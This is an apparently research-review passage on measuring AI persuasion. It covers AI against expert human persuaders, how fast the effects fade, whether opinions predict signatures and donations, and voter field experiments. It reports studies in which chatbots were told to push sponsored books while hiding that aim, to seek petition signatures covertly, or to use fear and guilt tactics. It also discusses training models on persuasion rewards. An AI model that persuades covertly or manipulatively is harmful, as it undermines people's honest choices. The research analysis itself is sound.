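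In the United States, the share of people who said they would vote for Kamala Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a chat with the pro-Harris bot than after one with the pro-Trump bot. The pro-Trump bot raised Donald Trump's share by 2.2 points in the same comparison. The effects were larger in Canada (8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki).

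These numbers overstate what one campaign's bot would achieve compared with no conversation, because each compares two bots that argued for opposing candidates. Among Americans who talked with the pro-Harris bot, the share supporting Harris rose by 2.1 points after the chat. Among those who talked with the pro-Trump bot, the share supporting Trump rose by 1.4 points. Lin and colleagues had not planned the American analysis of vote choice in advance, although they had planned to analyse how likely people were to vote.

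Participants' self-rated likelihood of voting rose mainly among people who already supported the bot's candidate. Trump supporters rated their chance of voting 2.2 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump bot than after the pro-Harris bot, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.1 points higher after the pro-Harris bot. At least half of each group had put their chance at 100% before the chat, so their ratings could not rise. Among those who started below 100%, the differences were 4.0 and 5.2 points. In Canada neither bot clearly increased its own side's likelihood of voting, and in Poland only the pro-Trzaskowski bot did.

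American participants may have changed their opinions less because they already knew so much about the candidates. Earlier research that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. Instructing the Canadian pro-Poilievre bot to avoid facts and evidence reduced its effect on stated votes by 6.9 points.

### AI against practised human persuaders

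*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports in full the four experiments that Clark described. The first three measured opinions. Participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text, for a median of 14 minutes, and were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific users to world champion debaters, and the best in most groups could win up to £1,000.

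| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the ten positions themselves, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two studies exceeded the average for AI.

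The coaching was a small test of how well people learn from quick feedback. The returning debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed their old transcripts, how much each conversation had changed the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Compared directly with their earlier results, their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so it may not have improved at all.

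Noise is one likely reason. Each debater had about 20 scored conversations. On the opinion scale used for the sample sizes in the previous section, one person's answer varies by about 16 points by chance, after allowing for their earlier answer. If a debater compared ten conversations that used one argument with ten that used another, the standard error would be 7 points, far larger than the difference between most arguments. The reward model was trained on thousands of times as many conversations.

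The AI systems in this comparison, however, were general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4, used without a persuasion reward model. Their prompt was based on the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in the earlier experiments. Their advantage came largely from volume. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

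Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have published 24 example transcripts and withheld the rest. The UK AI Security Institute does not share transcripts with outsiders because they often contain personal data and because someone could use transcripts labelled with their outcomes to train persuasion models. There is some support for the second concern, since such transcripts were the main thing the earlier team needed to build the reward model.

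### How quickly changed opinions fade

In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited their participants back. In the three opinion studies 2,782 people answered again, about two-thirds of the original group, after 5 to 10 months. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, and the interval of −1.1 to 1.9 includes zero. AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points was statistically significant. (In the fourth study, on donations, no effect was detectable after about four and a half months.)

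The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, meaning they had not publicly fixed its design and analysis before collecting the data. But they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the main studies, so they had less freedom to pick a favourable method. People who had talked with AI were as likely to return as people who had talked with a human.

Other studies of AI conversations have measured opinions again after one or two months. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues surveyed participants in their first experiment again after a month. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief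 in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later.

| Study | Message | First effect | Later effect | Time | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | GPT-4o conversation, ten positions | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 1 month | 36% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | GPT-4o conversation, wider set of positions | 9.0 points | 3.8 points | 1 month | 42% |
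| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 200-word message by GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 1 month | 50% |
| Lin and colleagues | Conversation about a candidate | Varies by country | – | Over 1 month | About a third |
| Costello and colleagues | Conversation about a conspiracy theory | About 20% less belief | About the same | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | AI conversation | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months | 14% |
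| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | Human conversation | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5–10 months | 5% |

Most of the loss seems to come early. If 36% of an effect survived the first month and the same proportion survived each later month, less than 0.01% would remain after ten months. The expert comparison found that 14% remained. The two studies used different models and positions, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the effect fades within weeks and a smaller part lasts much longer.

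The conspiracy result is the exception, perhaps because Costello and colleagues changed beliefs about whether something had happened. A person who learns that a piece of evidence was wrong may have little reason to return to the old belief. Policy opinions also depend on what people value, and people keep hearing arguments on both sides in the news. This explanation is plausible, but comparing separate studies cannot establish it.

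Most of the effect of political advertising fades quickly. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, worked with the campaign of a sitting Texas governor. The campaign randomly assigned when its television advertisements started in each area and how often they ran, while the researchers polled voters daily. The advertisements had strong but short-lived effects on voting preferences. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, studied the 2000 presidential election and the 2006 state and congressional races. They also found that most of the effect decayed quickly, although some of the effect of presidential advertising lasted at least six weeks.

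Gerber and colleagues measured opinion during a real campaign, when other messages were competing for the same voters. Most participants in the AI experiments heard one side of an issue that nobody else was trying to persuade them about that week. Because of this difference, the studies don't establish that the effects of conversations last longer than those of advertisements.

With 14% of the effect remaining, a study run ten months after the conversation would need about 50 times as many people as one run straight after it, by the arithmetic in the previous section. Each round of results would also take most of a year.

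### Whether the best message today is the best one later

Fading can mislead a developer who selects messages by their initial effect only if some effects last longer than others, because otherwise the messages keep the same ranking.

In the study with the one-month follow-up, a conversation with GPT-4o was at first clearly more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by almost 3 points. A month later the two effects were 3.2 and 3.0 points, a gap well within the margin of error, and the conversation's lead had shrunk by a statistically significant amount. A developer who chose between them by the first rating would have picked the conversation, which takes several times as long, for little or no lasting benefit.

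In the expert comparison, AI led the human persuaders by 5.6 points at first and still led by 1.5 points at the follow-up. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as people did, although Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had reason to expect its effect to fade faster. Psychologists have found that opinions don't last as long when people have not thought carefully about the arguments, and AI's long, rapid messages may have left participants little time to think of objections.

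Two comparisons of two options each are too few to estimate ρ, the correlation in the selection formula between first and lasting effects across many messages. The first experiment used eight prompts, so it could in principle show whether the fact-heavy prompt was still the best after a month, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues do not report the one-month results by prompt. Their sample was probably too small for that comparison. In the larger set of conversations, the fact-heavy prompt led the basic one by 2.65 points. If 42% of that lead survived, detecting it would take about 6,000 people per prompt, under the same assumptions as the sample sizes in the previous section. The experiment had about 3,200 per prompt before anyone dropped out.

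No one knows whether the reward model's gains last, because the one-month follow-up covered only the first experiment, which the team ran before building the model. The table below assumes that 40% of the gain remains after a month and that the correlation with people's original answers falls from 0.85 to 0.70.

| Gain from the reward model | People per group, straight after the chat | People per group, one month later |
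|---|---|---|
| 2.32 points (Llama models) | 740 | 8,500 |
| 0.63 points (frontier models) | 10,000 | 116,000 |

An organisation that has already recruited 42,357 people could easily run a month-long test of the Llama gain. For the frontier models, the test would need more than five times as many people in its two groups as took part in all three experiments combined. A developer could reduce that number by testing a stronger form of training, if one exists.

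### What paid volunteers' ratings leave out

These experiments paid volunteers to take part. Voters have no such reason to spend 14 minutes on a political argument with a chatbot. Of the people who received a text, 1.7% talked with the Parsi campaign's agent. If the conversation moved each of them by 10 points, the average across everyone who received a text would be 0.17 points. The people who reply may also be easier or harder to persuade than survey volunteers.

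For a developer, misjudging the overall size of persuasive effects matters less than ranking models or prompts in the wrong order. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effects of messages on online volunteers correlated strongly with their effects on nationally representative samples. They argue that comparisons between models or prompts should therefore hold in the wider population even if the effect sizes differ. Weighting their own results to match the UK population by age, sex and education made almost no difference. But weighting cannot correct for willingness to talk with a chatbot, since everyone in the sample was willing.

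Some participants may also have changed their answers without changing their minds. Nature Asia (2025) notes that people in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. After hearing a polite case for a policy, a participant might move a slider a few points out of courtesy, or to give the researchers what they seem to want. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reply that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain this way. This is a good defence of the 1.9 points that remained, but it does not explain the loss of the other 11. Participants may have forgotten the arguments, reconsidered them or never really believed them.

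A reward based on ratings would favour both sincere changes of mind and those expressed out of politeness, and would do little to encourage honesty. In the expert comparison, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (correlation 0.05).

Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers. Someone can say they support a tax rise without paying it, or name a candidate and then stay at home on election day. Lin and colleagues accurately describe their results as changes in vote intentions, but each participant stated their intention minutes after hearing one side's case. In a campaign, the other side would have weeks to respond before the vote.

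## Experiments that record actions during the session

Some researchers have ended their surveys with a real action for participants to take. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two such studies with 14,779 UK adults.

The software gave each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs. A language model, instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim, then chatted with them for about seven minutes. The control group instead chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards, participants could sign by entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and clicking a button. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they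 finished every step.

The 2025 study also gave participants several ways to help the organisation with money or effort. The 2026 study compared eight persuasion strategies and offered one choice about money.

| Outcome | Study | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 2025 | +12.8 percentage points |
| Signing the petition | 2026 | +19.7 percentage points |
| Leaving money raised in the study with the organisation, not another charity | 2025 | +11.3 percentage points |
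| Directing 25p from the researchers to the organisation | 2026 | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of the participant's own bonus donated | 2025 | +4.9 percentage points (about 8p) |
| Clicks in a dull task that earned the organisation 3p each, up to 100 | 2025 | +2.3 clicks (about 7p) |

In the 2025 study, the conversation had less effect on acts that required more effort or money from participants. Signing a petition took a minute, and participants could leave money with the organisation or move it elsewhere but couldn't keep it. Donating meant giving up part of their pay, and the clicking was tedious. The effect on clicking stopped being statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. However, the outcomes use different units and the conversations with the models were aimed at getting signatures, so effort and money may not be the only reasons for the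 difference.

People gave more when the chatbot asked for money directly. In the fourth study of the expert comparison, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a ten-minute text conversation. Some talked with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI conversation raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The canvassers' 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 11.6, so the threefold ratio is uncertain, but AI's lead of 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1) is clear.

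By Lehr's rule, detecting a 19.7-point effect on signing takes only about 100 people per group. Participants also sign in the same session as they rate their opinions, and the researchers know exactly who signed. A developer who wanted signatures could therefore train a model using them as the reward, without a proxy. Neither team did this, but the petition results did influence the donation study. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues chose a prompt that told the model to explain what individual donations achieve, partly because a similar prompt had worked in the petition research. They did not test a different prompt alongside it, so no one knows how much the choice helped.

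### Whether opinions and signatures favour the same strategies

A developer who wants signatures but trains a model on opinions needs messages to rank in roughly the same order on both measures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this by measuring how each version of the conversation affected support for the petition and signing. Across the 15 versions in the 2025 study (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the 2026 study, the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero. The team preregistered the 2026 analysis, but the 2025 analysis was exploratory.

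Each of the 2026 strategies was a set of instructions to the model:

- arouse empathy and outrage;
- help the person make a concrete plan of when and how to act;
- encourage them to see themselves as someone who acts on their values;
- lead them from small agreements to an explicit pledge;
- have them imagine regretting that they did nothing;
- give facts about the issue;
- give facts about what individual actions achieve;
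- choose freely among all of these.

The free choice increased signing the most (+23.7 points), followed by planning (+21.2) and pledges (+20.6). Facts about the issue increased it the least (+16.2), although this prompt had the largest effect on opinions and had also been the most persuasive in the UK AI Security Institute's earlier experiments. In the 2025 study, it raised petition support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the two kinds of prompt had almost the same effect on signing (12 and 13 points).

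Participants' reports of how much they had learned fit this pattern. Across the 15 versions, reported learning correlated at 0.87 with the effect on petition support and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. The 2026 figures were 0.85 and −0.16.

Opinion changes and extra signatures may also come from different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who did not support the petition before the conversation, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. The researchers' checks suggest that this split is not explained by supporters having little room to move up the scale, as when someone already rates a petition 6 out of 7. Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in how likely Americans said they were to vote. A reward based on average opinion change would push a model towards arguments that move the unconvinced, even though more signatures might be available from people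 who already agree.

### What correlations of 0.05 and 0.18 can rule out

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that research that measures only opinions may badly misjudge AI's influence on behaviour. In the heading for this part of the results, they go further and call changes in attitude and behaviour "uncorrelated". The data do not establish that, because 15 versions and eight strategies provide very few data points for estimating a correlation.

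The usual approximation transforms r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n points. Converting the ends of the interval back gives these ranges:

| Study | Points | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| 2026 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

True correlations of 0.5 and zero fit both studies equally well. If the correlation is 0.5, a developer who chose messages by opinion would still get half the gain available from choosing by behaviour, according to the selection formula for choosing the best of several messages. Opinions would be useless for this purpose if the correlation is zero. With eight strategies, the observed correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take about 30 strategies, even with perfect measurements.

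Chance errors in the measured effects also pull the correlation towards zero. In the test that compared the eight strategies on signing, the statistic was 22.4, but it would have averaged 7 if all eight had worked equally well. This implies that about 31% of the variation in measured signing effects was noise. That much noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.42, a small loss compared with the width of the interval. The 2025 study was probably noisier, since it had only about 430 people per version. The correlation could also be biased upwards, because the same participants supplied both measures. If one group happened to contain more agreeable people, both of its measured effects would be higher.

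The strategies' effects on signing also varied little, which left little variation for opinion to predict. They ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while effects on petition support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Conversations that asked for a signature got many, whichever strategy they used. Opinion does distinguish these conversations from a chat about recycling, but that is a much easier test than ranking eight strategies that all increased signing.

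One strategy, giving facts about the issue, has an unusually large influence on the 2026 result. It ranked first of eight on opinion and last on signing, and with so few points, one such case can hide a relationship among the other seven. A rough reconstruction from the published averages and ranges puts the correlation among those seven at about 0.5 or higher, assuming that the issue facts had the largest effect on petition support. Excluding a strategy after seeing its result is not a fair test, and seven points would prove little anyway. But opinion might predict fairly well how most strategies rank on signing, and be misleading mainly for those that inform people without asking much of them.

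The evidence about the fact-heavy prompt is stronger than the evidence about the correlation. Its effect on signing was about 4 points below the average of the other strategies, a gap of more than twice the standard error even on cautious assumptions. The 2025 study found neither a clear disadvantage nor an advantage. So a fact-heavy prompt can change opinions more than other prompts do without producing more signatures.

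A developer who picked from the eight by opinion would have chosen this prompt and gained 16.2 points, compared with an average of 19.7 for a random choice and 23.7 for the best strategy. But the extremes of a set of noisy estimates are usually exaggerated, and after allowing for noise the true gap between best and worst is closer to 5 points than 7.5. Even the worst strategy would have kept at least two-thirds of the best one's benefit. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that getting people to talk to the AI may be harder than finding the right rhetorical technique.

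### Evidence from 317 earlier studies

Much broader research supports the use of quick measures. In *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe (2021) asked whether message designers can test messages on attitudes or intentions when testing them on behaviour is impractical. He drew on 317 studies of 22 message variations. Each variation is a choice between two ways of making an appeal, such as a leaflet on what people gain by exercising or one on what they lose by not exercising.

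O'Keefe tested whether one message's advantage over another was about as large for behaviour as for attitudes. He compared effect sizes within studies, so the attitude and behaviour measures came from the same participants and the same pair of messages. He found that the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour, and he recommends them as a convenient and accurate way to test messages.

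Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues list this paper among four works showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, but its conclusion is nearly the opposite. Both sets of results can be right. When a variation makes little difference to anything, its effects will look similar on every outcome, and that similarity does not help a designer choose between versions. The petition studies also asked what people thought of the petition, which is further from signing than an intention to sign would be. Planning and pledge strategies target intentions directly, so a question about the petition's merits might miss much of their effect.

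O'Keefe's evidence deserves more weight on the general question than the petition studies' correlations across 15 and eight points, because it covers far more messages and those correlations are too imprecise to contradict it. But his studies predate current conversational AI, which can switch from arguing a case to planning the act within one chat. In the petition experiment, participants said whether they wished to sign before they reached the form, which is close to stating an intention. Comparing the strategies on that answer and on completed signatures would directly test whether O'Keefe's advice holds for AI conversations. If intentions are the better guide, the stated votes that Lin and colleagues collected are more useful to a persuader than ratings of policies.

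### Choices that cost money

Choosing a product is another quick act that advertisers can observe. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American eBook readers picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better on average than the rest. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models.

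| How participants met the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

After participants chose a free book, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of it to test whether they valued their choice. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, because those who had merely given in would have taken the dollar.

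The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book, so few people felt strongly about their choice. With about 400 people per group, the study would also probably have missed a difference smaller than 10 percentage points. After people learned which books were sponsored and why, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group.

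The dollar offer still gives a rough idea of how free choices relate to choices that cost money. If people kept sponsored books as often as other books, about 35% of the time, then about 21% of those who used the persuasive chatbot kept a sponsored book, compared with 8% of those who used the search page. The difference between the groups falls from 39 percentage points for the free choice to about 14 for keeping the book, but the ratio hardly changes. A developer who optimised the free choice would therefore also increase the share of people who kept a sponsored book at a small cost to themselves. The persuasion changed which book people took but didn't make them more willing to give up money for a book.

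Satisfaction was a worse guide to behaviour. People who used the chatbots were more satisfied with the experience than people who searched, but they were no more likely to keep the book and no more confident that it suited them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a similarly uneven relation between opinions and actions. Its nine studies tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model argued for one side of a policy question, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. The comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments, so the results show what AI added to written arguments, whereas the petition studies compared AI with no argument at all.

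| Subject | Opinions, AI compared with cards | Commitment without money | Commitment of bonus money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More change | More people agreed to sign a petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Finance | More change | No clear difference in requests for an adviser | More people invested |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference in requests for an adviser | No clear difference in paying for a trial |

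In policy and finance, AI changed opinions more than the cards did, but only one of the two actions showed the same pattern in each domain, and it was a different action each time. Indian participants made more commitments on health and policy than British and American participants, even though fewer of them strengthened their opinions. That difference may reflect different habits of giving or different views of the bonus, so it is weak evidence about the AI's effect.

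Akbulut and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no response from participants. They used a language model to count manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. Telling the chatbot to use these tactics raised the share of its messages that contained one from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made no clear difference to people's opinions or commitments on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. A developer who rewarded a model for such tactics would be training it on a behaviour that is easy to count but does little to persuade.

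These experiments differ in how real the acts were. The petition signatures and charity donations were real. In Salvi and colleagues' study, both participants and researchers expected the chosen books to be delivered. Practical problems prevented this after the data had been collected, so people who had kept their book received its price in cash. In the Google DeepMind studies, the organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, and nobody actually donated, invested or bought anything. Participants' decisions are still informative if they believed the story, but agreeing to sign a petition anonymously is easier than giving a real organisation one's name and email address.

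### Four and a half months after the donation

In their September 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave the donation study's participants a new £1 bonus and asked again how much they would donate to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. People who had talked with AI gave 1.4 points more than people who had talked with a canvasser (interval −2.2 to 5.0).

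The upper end of that interval is about a third of AI's original 14.7-point lead, so most of the lead had disappeared. This does not show that effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on opinion. AI kept about 27% of its lead over human persuaders in the opinion studies, and the same share of the donation lead would be about 4 points, which is inside the interval.

If a message's effect on opinion fades after the session, that may not matter much to a charity, because the first donation has already been made. The same is true of a signature on a petition. Persistence becomes important when the persuader wants a regular donor or when the act can only take place later.

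The acts in these experiments also required little of participants. Participants gave away part of a bonus they had just received, at most £1 in the donation study. When Salvi and colleagues tried a $2 offer in a pilot, almost everyone took the cash. Both Hackenburg teams describe the acts they measured as low-cost or low-stakes. Participants also acted within minutes of the conversation, while the arguments were fresh in their minds and before anyone could rebut them.

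A developer can therefore get immediate feedback on some real behaviour and could train a model on it much as on opinions. But a signature is, like an opinion, only a proxy for a vote. The voter has to remember the case or still believe it weeks later, and then go to a polling station without a chatbot asking her to. None of these experiments followed participants that far.

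## Field experiments on voting

A field experiment on voting follows people from a real campaign's message to the election, so it includes the weeks of forgetting and rival messages that the petition and donation studies left out. In the United States, officials record who voted, and data companies combine these records into voter files. A voter file shows whether a person voted, and often whether they voted early, but never for whom. Researchers call turnout measured from these records validated turnout, to distinguish it from people's own reports. States update the records weeks or months after the election. Because the ballot is secret, researchers can learn how a person voted only by asking them. Officials publish vote choice only as totals for each precinct, a small area that often has about a thousand voters.

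These limits leave researchers with three main designs.

| Design | Unit of random assignment | Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout trial | Individual voters | Whether each person voted, from official records | No information about vote choice |
| Precinct randomisation | Whole precincts | Official vote totals | Needs a very large campaign |
| Survey after a placebo conversation | People who open the door | The vote people say they will cast or have cast | Relies on self-reports |

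### What turnout records can show

Turnout trials can be very large because looking up one more voter in the voter file costs almost nothing. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,999,282 registered voters in five battleground states. During the 2020 presidential race, Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It withheld the advertisements from a random holdout group. Facebook matched about 60% of the other voters to accounts, and the average matched person received 754 advertisement impressions. The large dose was a response to critics of earlier field experiments, including a pollster who had compared those studies to checking people's health after they had eaten a single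 potato chip.

Turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower among the targeted voters than in the holdout group, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. The standard error was 0.12 points, so the trial could reliably have detected an effect of about a third of a point. Eight months of advertising therefore had almost no average effect on whether people voted.

Acronym mainly wanted to change how people voted, which the voter file does not record. Aggarwal and colleagues looked for indirect signs by dividing voters according to a commercial score that predicts support for Trump. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant (p = 0.036). The advertisements may have lowered some people's opinion of Trump, or only changed their enthusiasm for voting.

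This second result is weaker than the first. Aggarwal and colleagues had planned to compare voters by party registration, but registration data were missing for 72% of them. They switched to the Trump score after seeing early-voting data but before seeing final turnout. The pattern was strongest in early voting (1.0 points in Biden's favour) and slightly reversed among people who voted in person.

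An organisation can also lose its records during a long wait. Acronym changed its data systems during the campaign and did not keep a full list of the voters it had targeted. The researchers could analyse the trial only because an employee had saved part of the list in February 2020. The saved part excluded everyone over 55.

The main difficulty for a persuader who wants to improve its messages is working out how much each one contributed, because the holdout comparison measures only the combined effect of Acronym's 536 different advertisements.

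In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed all political advertisements from the feeds of a random subset for six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge, polarisation or campaign donations. Removing both parties' advertisements measures their net effect, so one side's gains could have offset the other's. This seems less likely because the researchers also found no detectable effect among Democrats or Republicans separately, and parties aimed most presidential advertisements at their own supporters.

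An advertising effect can be too small for an experiment to detect and still justify its cost. According to a Cato Institute research brief on the study, the results rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 of extra spending. Earlier research estimated that television advertising gains about 6 votes per $1,000. The online advertisements in the experiment could therefore have been five times as cost-effective as television, or they could have had no effect. Retailers face the same problem when they measure the return on their advertising.

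### Randomising whole precincts

A campaign has to assign entire precincts to receive its message or not if it wants to measure the effect on actual votes. Pons did this in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (2018) with François Hollande's campaign in the 2012 French presidential election, whose volunteers knocked on five million doors. The sample covered 4,674 precincts and 5.02 million voters, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*. The canvassing ran from February to May and covered both rounds.

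The visits, which lasted a few minutes, did not change turnout but raised Hollande's share of the vote in the first round. Pons estimates that they accounted for a quarter of Hollande's winning margin in the second round, or roughly 0.8 of about 3.3 percentage points. In an interview with the American Economic Association, he suggested that the volunteers had won over undecided people who were going to vote anyway. The effect persisted in later elections.

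One advantage of precinct totals over individual data is that researchers can look up how a precinct voted last time. Suppose a party's vote share varies between precincts with a standard deviation of 10 points. By Lehr's rule, detecting a 1-point effect would take 1,600 precincts per group, or about 1.7 million voters at the average precinct size in Pons's study. If precincts' previous results correlate at 0.95 with their new ones, adjusting for the previous results would reduce this to about 160 precincts and 170,000 voters per group. That is still about four times the 40,000 voters per group that researchers would need if they could see individual ballots.

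A precinct total also includes people who were out when the volunteers called. The method therefore suits messages that reach a large share of an area's voters, and few campaigns reach that many.

### Surveys after a placebo conversation

Most field experiments on vote choice instead rely on surveys. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing studies with nine of their own, which they ran with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. Their own field experiments used the placebo design in four steps:

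1. Working America recruited voters by mail for online surveys with dozens of questions on politics, society and culture, so that people would be less likely to connect the surveys with a later visit.
2. Canvassers visited these voters. The script was the same for everyone until the voter had confirmed their name, and only then moved on to either the campaign's case or an unrelated topic.
3. Working America invited everyone who had come to the door, in both groups, to follow-up surveys and paid them in gift cards.
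4. The researchers compared the two groups' support for the candidate.

Opening with the same words matters because otherwise different kinds of people might stay to talk in each group, which would bring back confounding.

Across all studies conducted in the last two months of a general election, canvassing and phone calls raised support by an average of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The average for mail, television and online advertising was 0.28 points (−0.27 to 0.83). Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate of the average effect is zero. The intervals include an effect of half a point, which could decide a close race, but exclude an average effect of 2 points or more.

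Campaigns found effects when they contacted voters early and measured the result immediately. Four studies measured support again later, and three also repeated the same kind of contact close to the election. In Texas, the effect of early television advertisements faded within a week, many months before the election. The table gives effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

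| Study | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured again later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislator | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | – |

Kalla and Broockman read this as evidence that early persuasion decays and late persuasion fails. The direction is consistent, but the later measurements are noisy. Across the four studies, the average effect weighted by precision was 4.1 points at first and −0.1 points later, with an interval of about −2.2 to 1.9 for the later figure. The best estimate is that none of the effect lasted, but the data are compatible with almost half of it lasting. Lin and colleagues found that one-third of the effect of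 AI conversations persisted, which falls within that range.

Chance may also have exaggerated some of the early effects, which would make the later decline look steeper than it was. The Ohio canvassers also talked about the presidential race in the same visits, and their immediate effect on it was only about half a point. An earlier Ohio canvass, in May and June, had a similarly small effect on the Senate race.

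Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by October voters have heard most of what they care to know, and nearly all of them choose by the party label on the ballot. Results from contests where party labels don't distinguish the candidates fit this explanation. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. The estimate in the last week of the campaign was still 9 points, but it was no longer statistically significant.

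This view explains Hollande's campaign less well, because French voters also knew the candidates' parties. France may differ because a visit from a volunteer stood out more there than it would in Ohio. J-PAL notes that French parties had historically done little canvassing, and that broadcasters must give candidates equal coverage.

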